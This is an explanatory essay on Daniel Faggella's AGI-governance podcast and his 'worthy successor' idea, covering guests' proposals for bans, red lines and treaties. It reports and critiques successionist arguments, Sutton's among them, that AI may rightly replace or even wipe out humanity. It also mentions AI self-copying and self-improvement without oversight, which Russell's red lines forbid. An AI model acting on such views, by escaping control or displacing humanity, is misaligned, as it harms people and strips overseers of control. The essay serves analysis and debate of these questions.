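# Daniel Faggella's interviews on AGI governance and his idea of a "worthy successor"

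## Who Faggella is and why he wants states to agree on AGI

Daniel Faggella is a market researcher and podcast host who founded Emerj, a firm that studies how companies use artificial intelligence. He also campaigns for international rules on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across the full range of intellectual work. He expects AGI to make posthuman minds possible. These would come after present-day humans and could be AI, heavily altered humans or a merger of the two. He wants states to agree on which of these minds to aim for before they go to war over them.

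Faggella's day job is at Emerj, which tracks where AI earns money or changes routines in banks, drug companies and retailers. The podcaster John Koetsier said in *After AGI with Dan Faggella* that Faggella had interviewed nearly a thousand AI leaders. The United Nations and INTERPOL have invited him to speak, mostly about near-term matters such as deepfakes, cybersecurity and policing. He says he has pressed the longer-term question since 2013 and founded Emerj because of it. He also discussed with Robert Wright (2026) how positive psychology, the study of what makes lives go well, led him to AI research.

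Most of the executives he meets do not want to discuss any of this. He told Koetsier that they picture their children at the family lake house in 20 years, with a better phone and a self-driving car. Some find AGI far-fetched, and he believes others cannot bear to think about it. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio once told him that AI risk did not merit consideration, but later changed his mind. Faggella says he generally has to interview people after such a change for them to have a view worth recording. His interviews are therefore evidence mostly of the views of people who already took AGI seriously, though those people disagree widely.

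### The podcast

Faggella announced *The Trajectory* around 2023, when the Biden administration was restricting exports of AI hardware to China. In *Introducing 'The Trajectory'*, he promised to cover the "realpolitik" of AGI, meaning its politics as a matter of power and interest, and set three questions for the show. Who are the powerful players in AGI, and what are their incentives? What kind of posthuman future are people moving toward, or should they be moving toward? And what should they do about it?

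Faggella had two complaints about the existing debate. The first was that people argued about near-term policy, such as whether to speed AI up or slow it down, and about how to make it safe, without asking what they were building it for. The second was that they moralized: founders called every attempt at regulation anti-capitalist, policymakers accused founders of caring only about profit, and in his view neither side got anywhere. The complaint about moralizing is easy to accept. It is harder to accept his treatment of safety as a minor disagreement compared with the question of what AI is for, because a well-chosen goal is of little use if builders cannot make an AI pursue it.

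By 6 October 2026 the listing for Faggella's *The Trajectory* ran to 69 episodes. Apart from a trailer and a short opening series called AGI Destinations, they fall into six series:

| Series | Subject | Episodes | Latest guest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worthy Successor | Which posthuman intelligences deserve to steer the future | 34 | David Pearce, philosopher |
| AGI Governance | What rules for AGI should achieve, and how | 12 | Aza Raskin, Center for Humane Technology |
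| Stewarding the Flame | What intelligence is, and what living things have that others lack | 7 | Eörs Szathmáry, evolutionary biologist |
| US-China AGI Relations | Ways to cooperate and avoid an arms race | 5 | Brad Carson, former US congressman |
| Early Experience of AGI | First effects on work and private life | 3 | Roman Yampolskiy, computer scientist |
| AI Safety Connect | Interviews linked to a 2025 side event of the Paris AI summit | 2 | Yi Zeng, Chinese Academy of Sciences |

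In the governance series, Faggella works from a fixed list of questions, which he gave in the notes to the second episode, *AI Cooperation and Competition Between the US and China*. He asks how important AGI governance is now on a scale of 1 to 10, what it should attempt, what it might look like in practice, and what innovators and regulators should do immediately. The latest episode in the series, *Why AGI Demands New Global Coordination*, came out on 3 April 2026. The show has since leaned toward philosophy and biology. The five newest episodes in Faggella's October listing, released between 14 August and 25 September, all belong to Worthy Successor or Stewarding the Flame.

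### "We Unite or We Fight"

Faggella argued for global rules before the podcast's governance series began, in an essay called *The International Governance of AI*, subtitled "We Unite or We Fight". He lists the essay as reading in his notes to several episodes. It doesn't say when he wrote it, but it was after Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI, $1 billion in July 2019, which he treats as the start of a contest over who should build superintelligence. The essay mentions no chatbot, which suggests that he drafted it before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. But it cites a piece on "substrate monopoly", and Emerj's version of that piece refers to events of mid-2023, so he may have revised one or the other.

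The essay starts from Faggella's view that people act in their own interest "at all times and under all circumstances", which philosophers call psychological egoism. He takes this view from the policy thinker Nayef Al-Rodhan. He argues that groups behave as individuals do, so an arms race is the default whenever a new technology confers power, with each party trying to control or crush its competitors. Each wants "unassailable relative power", a lead so great that whoever holds it makes the decisions for the planet. AGI and brain enhancement would offer such a lead, perhaps permanently, and the group that dominates them might found the last human empire. A war for that lead could involve autonomous weapons, engineered disease, nuclear strikes and AGI itself, and could end in human extinction.

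Faggella also argues that every species either dies out or turns into something else, and that technology is a sped-up form of evolution, which people may be able to slow and guide but cannot stop. For these reasons, he does not simply ask for a permanent ban. His idea of a "worthy successor" to humanity comes from a further, moral premise that the arrival of greater minds would matter more than anything before it.

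Psychological egoism is a stronger claim than the rest of Faggella's argument needs. People sometimes sacrifice themselves for strangers, and replying that they must have wanted to makes the theory impossible to refute. An arms race requires only that governments usually put their own security first and cannot be sure that rivals will hold back. A reader can therefore reject Faggella's account of human motives and still share his worry about races.

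When it was written, the essay predicted that very powerful AI and usable brain enhancement would arrive between about 2040 and 2060. Its argument about races does not depend on those dates, but an earlier arrival would leave less time to build the institutions Faggella wants.

### Steering and transparency

Faggella wants a global body with two tasks, which he calls steering and transparency. Steering means keeping an up-to-date "map" of possible futures and marking which ones humanity should approach or avoid, with the consent of populations and national leaders. Transparency means setting rules for the lawful development and use of intelligence technology, revising them as the technology changes, and running an international task force to detect stockpiling, aggression and reckless development. He expects this to be far more complex than nuclear non-proliferation agreements.

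A companion essay, Emerj's *The SDGs of Strong Artificial Intelligence*, explains why both tasks are hard. Its title refers to the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, which mostly concern relieving suffering, and nearly everyone can support aims such as reducing hunger. There is no comparable consensus on whether people should spend their lives in virtual worlds, whether a conscious AI should spread through the galaxy, or whether governments should ban brain enhancement to keep present-day humans dominant. Faggella expects conflict if each country pursues its own answer. A common process would keep countries from repeating one another's experiments and give them a peaceful way to change course.

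Monitoring would also be difficult because inspectors cannot read the code on every computer in the world, especially those not connected to a network. The body would instead have to look for outward signs that a certain kind of research is under way. The essay does not identify these signs, so it leaves open how transparency would work in practice. It cites chemical weapons agreements and nuclear monitoring as precedents, but calls the nuclear system imperfect.

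In the main essay Faggella gives the planning in five steps, which run from the far future back to the present:

1. Settle ultimate values and distant goals.
2. Sort better from worse scenarios for the next 100 to 200 years.
3. Do the same for the next 20 to 60 years.
4. Work out which policies and norms must be in place now to reach the better of those nearer scenarios.
5. Decide what individuals, nations and organizations should each do to shape them.

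He also wants people to feel some solidarity across borders, and suggests building it through instant AI translation, student exchanges, international conferences and the spread of democracy. He acknowledges that his faith in democracy may be a Western bias and that governments could use the exchanges for espionage or propaganda.

### Who controls the computing

Faggella thinks the fight would be over the "computational substrate", the servers and chips that run AI and host people's digital lives. Emerj's *Substrate Monopoly* argues that for the rest of the century, all competition between the most powerful nations and organizations will ultimately be for control of it. He expects work, friendship and entertainment to move into virtual worlds that AI generates on demand. Software always needs hardware, so whoever controls the machines would control nearly everything people value.

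Faggella sorts the contenders into five groups: makers of AI infrastructure, developers of the core AGI models, companies that own the relationship with users (such as Apple, Google, Meta, Amazon and TikTok), governments, and intergovernmental organizations. He compares the infrastructure makers to the people who sold shovels in a gold rush, who took less risk but did not get the biggest payout. He thinks the companies that stand between users and everything else are better placed, so what he calls control of the substrate is closer to control of access to it.

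Faggella thinks governments have military force and the law on their side, but are held back by slow, clumsy regulation and a shortage of AI talent, especially in the West. He can imagine a defence agency taking over a leading developer, most likely through a contract that the developer could not refuse. He writes that no one imagines intergovernmental organizations will win, but he still wants them to have a larger role as arbiters. He points to the global minimum tax on companies, which 138 countries endorsed through the OECD, a group of mostly rich states. He hopes many governments will feel threatened by AI companies, as they did by multinationals that avoided tax.

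The claim that *all* great-power competition will take this form is too strong for the evidence. Faggella cites Japan's falling birth rate, shut-ins and suicides as early signs of a flight into virtual life, but those trends have many possible causes. States would also still compete over territory, food and energy. A narrower claim is more plausible, that computing could become a leading source of economic and military power even if people continue to live mostly in the physical world.

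### Why would selfish states sign?

If every state seeks unassailable power, it is hard to see why one would help build a body that denies it that power. An agreement most needs the consent of the countries and companies most able to build advanced AI, but in Emerj's companion essay Faggella expects them to oppose international governance because they gain from its absence. He expects the weaker ones to call for it. If governance comes anyway, he expects that the strong will want permanent seats, as in the UN, and will want to keep the most advanced research at home. He thinks some companies may embrace the rules early for political advantage.

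Faggella writes that united governance may be impossible without a war, and that a war with today's weapons might leave no one to govern. He considers agreement on long-term goals "probably impossible", and agreement on how to regulate equally so. He also thinks technology may advance too fast for any bureaucracy to keep up. He accepts that an ungoverned struggle might produce a more capable AI with better prospects of surviving and spreading, and says that no one can tell whether governance or an ungoverned struggle would bring more suffering. The companion essay calls the whole plan "unreasonably optimistic" and notes that many people also thought the United Nations could never exist.

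Faggella dismisses as childish the idea of converting the world to one moral code or teaching people to stop being selfish. In his view, those who design an international order should assume that everyone is selfish, including themselves and their allies, and accept that people will always disagree about values. They should look for arrangements that benefit people broadly while guarding against selfish motives. Where solidarity fails, he would settle for a shared sense that aggression risks mutual destruction.

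That reply is coherent but incomplete. A selfish state can accept limits on itself if it expects an unrestrained race to leave it worse off and can see that its rivals keep to the same limits. Both conditions may fail. A government that doubts the danger, or expects to win, has little reason to sign, and a prize as large and lasting as the one Faggella describes would make cheating tempting even under heavy penalties. Faggella wants to hedge against selfish motives, but he leaves it to others to design an institution that could do this and punish a superpower.

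The objection also applies more to steering than to transparency, though Faggella presents the two tasks as a pair. Steering requires some agreement about where to go, and the five steps begin with the hardest part of that agreement. Transparency requires less agreement, because two governments with opposite ideas of the good life may still each want to know what the other is building, and both may want to forbid the same few dangerous projects. His case for transparency would therefore hold even if steering failed.

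### The political matrix

Faggella has since built the Intelligence Trajectory Political Matrix, a tool for sorting these disagreements. David Wood and Calum Chace, who host the London Futurists podcast, heard him present it at a 2024 conference in Panama City and liked that it offered more than a choice between "accelerationists" and "doomers". They also discussed with him what he calls the political singularity, the point at which the public believes the most important political question is whether to build a godlike AI, and on what conditions.

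The matrix has three columns for the future a person wants. As he explained it to Koetsier, preservation means creating nothing that comes close to surpassing humanity. Progression accepts brain enhancement and strong AI, mostly as tools, with humans still at the centre. Ascension welcomes intelligence as far above people as people are above their remote ancestors. The three rows are the means: controlled (A), with strict national and international regulation; collaborative (B), with treaties and coordinating bodies much like today's; and open (C), with no regulation. Preservation under strict control is therefore A1, and ascension with no regulation is C3.

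Faggella puts Bengio at B2 and Yampolskiy, who regards strict control as necessary for human survival, at or near the border between A1 and A2. These are his readings of the two men, and he describes the grid as an aid to conversation that nobody should use as a label. The axes are not independent, as he partly concedes when he says that people who favour preservation drift toward control. Without rules, it is hard to see how anyone could keep the whole world from building AGI, so C1 is nearly empty.

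Faggella's own position is B3, ascension through international coordination, though he thinks it may make sense to stay around B2 for a while. He does not believe that the first strong AI to emerge from a race would automatically be worth handing the future to, and he wants enough coordination to prevent a reckless rush. The grid has no time axis, so it does not distinguish people who want ascension soon from those who, like Faggella, would wait.

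## The worthy successor: when should humans let an AI steer?

Faggella would wait for a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and valuable that a person would gladly let it, and not humanity, decide the future of life. He was discussing the idea in public by 3 May 2024, when the Future of Life Institute's *Dan Faggella on the Race to AGI* (2024) came out as a podcast. He has also written a definition that leaves out anyone's preference. In that definition, which Sutner quotes in *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*, a worthy successor exceeds all of humanity in "capability, intelligence, ability to survive and (subsequently) moral value". The word "subsequently" suggests that moral value follows from the other qualities. An AI could therefore meet the second definition but not the first, because a person might admit that it was cleverer and hardier than humanity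 and still not be glad to see it in charge.

Faggella's account centers on two traits, consciousness (the capacity to have experiences) and the power to keep creating new forms of life and value. He discussed both in a September 2025 talk in New York, which Sigal Samuel describes in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Faggella compared consciousness to a flame that may be the most precious thing in the universe. In his view, humanity is the torch that carries the flame for now, but it may not be the best one. An AI might carry it much further and bring about kinds of bliss and moral value that people cannot imagine. On a TechTarget podcast, he spoke of a "torch of life" and imagined a posthuman intelligence that could populate galaxies and perhaps escape into other dimensions.

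### How it differs from nearby views

Faggella doubts that AI can remain a tool permanently, as many people want. He told TechTarget that once AGI exists, humanity will probably "fade out" before long. He judges a mind by what it can experience and do, regardless of its ancestry, whereas advocates of human enhancement hope to keep some version of humanity going through life extension, brain implants or mind uploading.

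He also differs from accelerationists such as Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded the "effective accelerationism" movement in 2022. Verdon wants advanced AI as fast as possible, even at humanity's expense, and has faith that the universe tends toward greater intelligence. Like Verdon, Faggella isn't attached to biology, but he doesn't share this faith because he thinks the winner of a race could be unworthy. His forecasts weaken this position somewhat, since people's choice of successor matters less if they have little control over the outcome. He told TechTarget that he doesn't think people will have much control over how they fade out, though they might try to arrange "a nice way of bowing out".

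Journalists often call these views "AI successionism", the belief that AI should, or may rightly, replace humanity as the leading form of life. Samuel adds that successionists think it wrong to suppress AI, or even to align it with human values. This description only partly fits Faggella, because he wants rules that would restrain AI developers.

The philosopher Émile Torres (2026) thinks the label lets too many people escape criticism. *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* points out that many in Silicon Valley reject AI successionism but still want our biological species to be replaced by posthumans, in their case people who have merged with machines or uploaded their minds. The two programmes may look much the same to someone who refuses to be transformed, but the difference could determine whether someone who accepts survives in some form.

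*The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that such ideas spread because AI risk is painful to think about, and seeing humanity's replacement as heroic, desirable or inevitable eases the pain. This may well explain part of their appeal. But a comforting belief can also be true, so Faggella's argument needs an answer on its merits.

### The argument

It has four steps:

1. Every species dies out or becomes something else, and humans will too.
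2. Value lies in capacities such as consciousness, not in being human.
3. Greater minds could reach goods that are closed to us, as humans reach goods that are closed to horseshoe crabs.
4. So people should aim for a successor worth handing the future to.

### A forecast does not create a duty

Over a long enough time, humans will almost certainly change or disappear. Samuel, who thinks successionism is wrong, agrees that nobody can expect people to look the same in a thousand or a million years. But there is no set date for this. Horseshoe crabs have kept much the same body plan for over 400 million years, though individual species have come and gone. Humans might also have a very long time left, but much depends on whether they build something that shortens it.

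A trend in nature is also not a reason to help it along. Everyone dies, but no one concludes that doctors should stop working. Richard Sutton, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist and a guest in the Worthy Successor series, has elsewhere conflated what will happen with what should happen. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes him as holding that "succession to AI is inevitable" and also that people should not resist it. Inevitability would make resistance futile, but it would not make succession good. If succession is only likely, resistance might work, and Sutton needs a separate reason not to resist.

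Faggella can reply that he isn't deriving a duty from a trend. If something will follow humanity in any case, people are choosing among successors and should choose carefully. This is a good reply to anyone who hopes to keep the species unchanged forever, but a weaker one to someone who wants to wait 200 years, because waiting would keep the choice open while people learned more about minds.

Critics sometimes attribute a stronger view to Faggella. Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, takes him to argue that humans have a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside. Shapiro, who once believed in succession but now rejects it, compares this to a divine mandate. In New York, Faggella asked: if an AI can spread the flame far better than people can, shouldn't they let it? Answering yes would not settle when they should do so or who has the authority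 to decide.

### Value to whom?

Faggella told the New York audience that they could either tie their moral hopes "eternally to 23 chromosomes" or ask "the cosmic questions". The idea behind this choice has long been used in arguments about animals. If pain is bad because of how it feels, it is bad in a dog as well as a person, and presumably in a machine that can feel it. Google's co-founder Larry Page drew on the same idea in 2015, when he accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for not wanting digital minds to take over.

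Samuel objects that value is always value *to* someone, not something assigned from a cosmic vantage point, and that humans are valuable to themselves. "Human" has never been a fixed category, since even farming changed the shape of our jaws. Samuel wants a humanism that helps us decide which changes to embrace, not one that defends the human body as it stands. The philosopher Shannon Vallor, whom Samuel interviewed, calls the older version of humanism "naive".

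Faggella's best reply is that a conscious AI would also be someone. Its joys would have value to it, and Samuel's principle gives no reason to ignore them. This shows that such an AI would matter, but not that it would matter *instead* of us or that its happiness could make up for our disappearance. Parents who learn that another couple could have raised a happier child do not conclude that their own child should be replaced. To conclude that conscious AIs may replace us, Faggella has to assume that value can be added up across beings and that a large enough gain for some outweighs the loss of others.

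One reader defended that assumption in a comment on *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism*, arguing that anyone who says what determines value has to accept that replacing humans might turn out to be best by that standard. The reader thought many versions of succession were obviously bad and wanted great caution before any irreversible step, but considered it illegitimate to rule out every version now. The argument works for theories that tell people to produce as much of some good as possible, but not for theories on which people have claims, such as a claim not to be killed, that no total amount of good can override.

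### Is anyone in there?

Two hypothetical AIs have equal power. Each can run an economy, design its own improvements and settle other star systems, but only one is conscious. In Faggella's flame comparison, only the conscious AI carries the flame. His written definition distinguishes them less clearly, because they are equal in capability, intelligence and ability to survive, and if moral value follows from those, they are equal in moral value too. His emphasis on consciousness suggests that he would reject that result, so the definition needs consciousness as a separate condition.

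The astronomer Martin Rees put this condition at the centre of his interview, which Faggella titled "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside". According to The Trajectory's *Martin Rees*, he sees humanity as a stepping stone between Darwinian life and artificial minds that build successors of their own. Rees thinks the real tragedy would be squandering the chance of a far more diverse future, not the loss of our species. His argument for stepping aside therefore depends on whether those artificial minds are conscious.

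Nobody can yet confirm that a machine is conscious. An AI that has learned from human writing can describe grief or the smell of coffee whether or not it feels anything, so what it says about its own feelings is weak evidence. The philosopher Susan Schneider's episode in the series is titled "Intelligence Is Everywhere, Consciousness Maybe Not", and if an AI can be intelligent without being conscious, its intelligence is weak evidence too. Another guest, the philosopher and neuroscientist Michael Johnson, describes his work in the notes to Faggella's *Michael Johnson* as "how to turn consciousness into a real science", which implies that it is not one yet.

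Nobody can prove that other people are conscious either, but they have brains like ours and came about in the same way, which supports the inference that they are. With a machine, we have mostly behaviour to go on, and its makers trained it to behave like us.

The two possible mistakes are also not equally bad. If people refuse to hand over to a conscious AI, they may wrong it and delay some great good. If they hand over to an unconscious one and then die out, consciousness ends, at least on Earth. Faggella's own values therefore give a strong reason for delay, perhaps a stronger one than he has acknowledged.

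### The view from the horseshoe crab

A horseshoe crab cannot follow a symphony or a mathematical proof, and no explanation would help it. Humans may likewise be unable to grasp goods that a larger mind could enjoy. This is the most persuasive part of the argument, because it would be odd if evolution had given humans access to every worthwhile experience.

The comparison is less comforting from the crab's side, because people catch horseshoe crabs and bleed them to test vaccines for contamination. The crabs have had no share in human music or mathematics. A crab also cannot judge whether human life is better than its own, and by the same reasoning humans could not judge what is valuable in the life of a mind that far above them. That is awkward for a definition built on what a person would *gladly* prefer, because people would have to prefer something whose main attractions they could not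 understand.

Faggella could answer that children cannot understand most adult pleasures and are still right to want to grow up. But a child becomes the adult who enjoys those pleasures, while present-day humans would not become the AI unless they merged with it, which would be closer to enhancement than to succession.

A greater mind might also not care about anything good. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher and guest on the show, wrote about this possibility in his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. He uses "deep atheism" to mean a fundamental mistrust of nature and of bare intelligence, and takes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as its model. A deep atheist does not expect a mind to be good just because it is intelligent. Carlsmith is sympathetic to much of this outlook, though he calls himself a shallow atheist. A deep atheist can accept that greater minds *could* reach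 greater goods, as the horseshoe crab comparison shows, and still think that most of the minds people might build would not.

### Whose glad preference?

Faggella has mostly tried the idea out on people who build AI or think about it for a living. In 2025, at a $30 million mansion in San Francisco, he held a symposium on the posthuman transition. Tangermann reports in *Perchance to Dream*, drawing on WIRED's account, that Faggella said the guests included founders of AI companies valued at up to $5 billion. Faggella complained that the big laboratories know AGI is likely to end humanity but do not talk about it.

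The invitation-only New York symposium followed that September at the New York Academy of Sciences. Guests came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that help shape US policy. Samuel had to agree to name only the keynote speakers. One of them, former member of Congress Brad Carson, dissented outright. "There is an option out there where AI is just a tool for us", he told the audience, and he wanted that tool to help humans flourish. Faggella called him brave and said this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with Carson.

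If Faggella was right about the room, his definition has a problem, because it depends on what a person would gladly prefer, and he estimated that nearly everyone outside it would side with Carson. Recent polling points the same way. Blue Rose Research surveyed slightly more than 2,000 Americans, and Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, concludes that they do not find Silicon Valley's visions of an AI utopia desirable. Blue Rose did not ask about a worthy successor, but people who dislike a utopia that AI companies designed for humans would probably not like one without humans in charge.

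Few people could bring about a handover. In an interview with Qureshi, the writer Jasmine Sun argues that so few people can build frontier AI that their personal beliefs may settle decisions for a whole civilization. Teslo gives an example of how far removed these people can be from everyone else. Tao Lin, a researcher at Anthropic, said in an interview that people should be angry with him and everyone else developing AI, and added, "We live in a bubble. I won't meet those people."

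Faggella's plan for a global body calls for the consent of populations, which suggests that he would not let a few people impose a successor on the many who refuse it. But requiring consent might postpone the successor indefinitely, and he believes that the arrival of greater minds would matter more than anything before it. He would have to either accept less urgency or require less consent.

His best response is to give people more time. Those who refuse today might feel differently after living beside such an AI for decades, and they could hand over one task at a time and take it back if things went badly. This works only while they can still take tasks back, and only if the AI does not shape their preferences in the meantime, since a superintelligence could probably make almost anyone welcome almost anything.

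A thought experiment by the blogger Scott Alexander removes most of these difficulties. *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Alexander wrote that people with a superintelligence of godlike intelligence and benevolence need only tell it, "Please arrange the universe as you see fit." He may be right, although some people would still want to run their own affairs, even if they did it less well. But Alexander assumes the AI is benevolent, and in practice people would have to find out whether it was.

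### Letting humanity die out

Faggella's written definition of a worthy successor doesn't require humans to survive. An AI that was conscious beyond doubt, happy and endlessly inventive could be worthy even if it let humanity die out. But Faggella does care how humanity ends. "The bigger question is how do we fade out?" he said on the TechTarget podcast. "Is it friendly? Is it bad?"

How humanity ends makes a large difference. In one case, people live comfortably for a thousand years and have fewer and fewer children. In another, the AI takes the land and energy that people need, and they starve. Some people might gladly accept the first ending, but hardly anyone would accept the second. The definition based on preference distinguishes these endings, but the one based on capability and survival does not, because the AI may be equally strong in both.

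An AI could have the two central traits, consciousness and creativity, and still be cruel. Humans have both, and they have wiped out many species. Faggella discussed virtue in his interview with Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Requiring virtue as well would rule out cruel AIs, but it would bring back the disagreements about values that Faggella hoped to get past by looking beyond the human species.

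Some people in his circle would accept even human extinction. At drinks after the New York symposium, a researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that it was fine if humans did not survive, because AIs had learned from human text and the human spirit would live on in them. Faggella's own standard rejects this argument unless the AIs are conscious, since human text can survive without anyone left to feel anything.

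Sutton comes close to the same acceptance with a different argument. In remarks made outside the show, which Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* reprints from a *Wall Street Journal* essay, he compared AIs to children and asked whether a parent would want a button to turn a child off. Asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he said there was nothing sacred about human DNA. But someone can agree that human DNA isn't sacred and still object to killing humans. The comparison with children doesn't support his view either, because parents who give up control of their children don't thereby agree that the children may kill them.

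### A successor with people in it

Other guests would rather change what humanity hands over, and to whom. Carlsmith's episode is titled "A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the 'Successor'". On this view, a whole society that has become wiser with AI's help deserves to steer, rather than a single mind that people choose and then obey. Faggella notes in *Joe Carlsmith* that Carlsmith, then a senior adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, spoke only for himself. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in his interview, favoured an AGI that lets human values evolve without replacing them.

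Both ideas avoid many of the problems above. A civilization can include the people who refuse to change, and it can correct itself if it was wrong about which machines are conscious. Values have also evolved before without a handover to a new species, as when people abolished slavery. The weakness is that a civilization full of powerful AIs may not stay under human influence for long, even if nobody decides to give it up. And if Faggella is right that the greatest goods are as far beyond us as proofs are beyond the crab, a future still guided by human values might never reach them. Carlsmith can accept this because he is sceptical of moral realism, the view that some things are good whatever anyone thinks of them. A sceptic can ask why people should give up their own values for goods that only another kind of mind could recognize.

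## Guests on global rules: bans, red lines, the UN and industry

Faggella wants a global body to steer toward a good posthuman future. Several of his guests want international rules to do nearly the opposite and stop anyone from building AGI for now. Others would let companies build it within limits that governments enforce, and one expects industry to work out the first rules itself. For some guests, Faggella's episode notes give little more than a job and a title, so the best evidence of their views comes from outside the show.

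### Stopping AGI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out the strictest plan in The Trajectory's *Human Augmentation as a Safer AGI Pathway*. States would sign a treaty confining advanced AI chips to monitored data centres. Scientists would use the delay to raise human intelligence before anyone tried again to build AGI. Yudkowsky added that governance is not his field.

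People with enhanced minds would have to design a machine with the right goals and notice when a design was going to fail. They could do this without having to overpower a machine far cleverer than themselves. Yudkowsky thinks today's researchers are too optimistic to design one and spot its failures reliably. But if overconfidence is the main fault, outside review and slower procedures might correct some of it without enhancing anyone's mind.

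Time is a bigger difficulty, because a child born with edited genes would need about 20 years to become a researcher. Brain implants might work sooner, but a company that could usefully connect neurons to silicon might also use that knowledge to build the AI that the treaty forbids. The treaty would therefore have to outlast many governments, and Yudkowsky claims no expertise in treaty design.

Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, called for restraint in The Trajectory's *Slamming the Brakes on the AGI Arms Race*. He has also campaigned in Washington with the advocacy group ControlAI for a ban on developing superintelligence, according to Everlast AI's *KI-Forscher schlägt ALARM* (2025). ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, appeared in the same governance series, in The Trajectory's *A Human-First AI Future*. A ban on superintelligence is narrower than a ban on AGI because companies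 could still lawfully build AI that matches people. They would need to know where to stop, though, and an AI that matched its designers could help build a more capable one.

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, spoke to Faggella at the 2025 side event in Paris. The notes to The Trajectory's *The Lynchpin Factors to Achieving AGI Governance* mistakenly call him the founder of the Future of Humanity Institute, which was Nick Bostrom's research centre at Oxford. The notes also seem to credit him with the essay "Keep the Future Human", whose author is Anthony Aguirre, also a physicist and the Future of Life Institute's executive director.

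Aguirre would close the "gates" to uncontrollable AGI and superintelligence, at least for a while, and build many other kinds of AI. In the *Engineering the future* section of Keep The Future Human, he argues that people can have the benefits without the risks if AI remains a human tool. It is easier to win support for this plan than for one that gives up the benefits, but a regulator would have to decide what counts as a tool. A program that fixes one bug on request is plainly a tool, but one that runs a company's research for a month may not be, and the same model might do both jobs.

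### The race as a prisoner's dilemma

Bans and limits both have to overcome the incentive to race. In The Trajectory's *Avoiding the Cliff of Uncontrollable AI*, Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who wrote *Human Compatible*, compares the AI race to a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other side does, each side does better by racing, yet both would do better if both held back than if both raced. The payoffs below are invented for illustration, with yours first in each pair and your rival's second.

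| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You restrain | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| You race | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Racing gives you 4 instead of 3 if your rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if your rival races. The same is true for your rival, so you both race and get 1 each, when you could have had 3 each by holding back.

Now suppose that a treaty punishes racing. If the chance of detection is *p* and the penalty is *F*, a racer loses *pF* on average. Against a restrained rival, racing then yields 4 − *pF* and restraint yields 3. Against another racer, racing yields 1 − *pF* and restraint yields 0. Restraint is therefore each side's best choice, whatever the other does, once *pF* exceeds 1. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, the penalty must be more than 2. If they catch one in ten, it must be more than 10.

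This result assumes that someone will impose the penalty, even on a superpower, and that inspectors never punish a side that complied. It also assumes that both sides care only about average payoffs, and that a side that cheats cannot escape punishment by winning first.

A treaty strong enough for an ordinary arms race could still fail if the prize for winning is much larger. Faggella fears a lead that no rival could ever challenge, so suppose that a lone racer gains 40 instead of 4. To deter a side that trusts its rival to hold back, *pF* must now exceed 37. If *pF* is only 10, each side will race only if it expects the other to hold back, which is the game of chicken.

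Some people doubt that the race has this structure. Yudkowsky expects that anyone who builds superintelligence with present methods will die along with everyone else. If so, the lone racer's payoff is a large negative number, not 4, and two sides that both understood this would hold back without the threat of a penalty. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts similarly asks, in *An easy coordination problem?* (Grace, 2026), what exactly makes coordination so hard when four of the people apparently caught in the race say themselves that AI poses a huge and imminent risk.

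One answer came up in Russell's conversation with Faggella, which Emerj re-released as The AI in Business Podcast's *Human Compatible AI and AGI Risks* (2025). A founder who believes that someone else will build the "sand god" anyway can choose whether to spend the last few months in glory or in shame, but cannot choose to survive. This reasoning fails if the few leading developers can each trust the others to stop, so Grace's question is a good one for them. It is a weaker question for governments that doubt the danger, because they still think there is something to win.

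### Russell's red lines

Russell wants governments to set red lines, which forbid a capability or behaviour outright, whatever its benefits. He was already making this case in 2023, when Fortune (2023) described his proposal as a series of limits laid down by governments across the globe. In the Emerj re-release, he gave four things that an AI must not do:

- copy itself
- break into other computer systems
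- impersonate a human
- improve its own abilities without human oversight

Developers would have to prove in advance that their systems will not cross these lines, just as the builder of a nuclear plant has to show that it is safe. Companies object that nobody knows how to meet such a requirement. Russell calls this objection a fallacy and said that "if you don't know how to not kill us", you should stop. He imagined an airline industry that bred ever larger birds to carry passengers. The birds kept eating the passengers, and the breeders eventually had to admit that they had picked a technology that could never be safe.

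Russell's proposal is much stricter than it appears from the list because it requires proof. Developers cannot currently prove such things about a large language model, so a government that took the standard literally would have to halt the most advanced systems. Russell's position would then be close to Leahy's in practice, though he would let companies resume as soon as they had a method they could vouch for. A weaker standard, such as passing a set of tests, would let work continue, but any problems the tests missed would go undetected.

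The four red lines would also restrict developers to different degrees. A company would lose little by telling users that they are talking to a machine. A limit on self-improvement would restrict developers more, since Russell complained that some laboratories openly have AI improve itself. "Human oversight" is also hard to define, because an engineer can nominally oversee AI-written code by approving a thousand lines without reading them.

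Russell would start with principles that everyone can accept, such as disclosure, and then move on to harder ones under a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Easy agreements can build the habits and staff that harder ones need, though they can also give governments an excuse to stop there. Russell said that one AI founder's best case was a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, because it would make governments take the danger seriously.

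### A treaty against something everyone wants

Irakli Beridze, who directs the Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics at UNICRI, the UN's crime and justice research institute, doubts that older treaties offer much of a model for governing AI. In The Trajectory's *Can the UN Help with Global AGI Governance?* (2025), he says chemical weapons were narrow in use, outdated and in the end unwanted, so states gave up little by banning them. Advanced AI, by contrast, has countless uses, is improving quickly and appeals to everyone, which he thinks makes governance both harder and more urgent.

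This is awkward for Faggella, who cites chemical weapons agreements as a precedent for the global body he proposes, and worse for anyone who wants to ban AGI. A government that signed such a ban would give up medicines, growth and military strength it hoped to gain from AGI.

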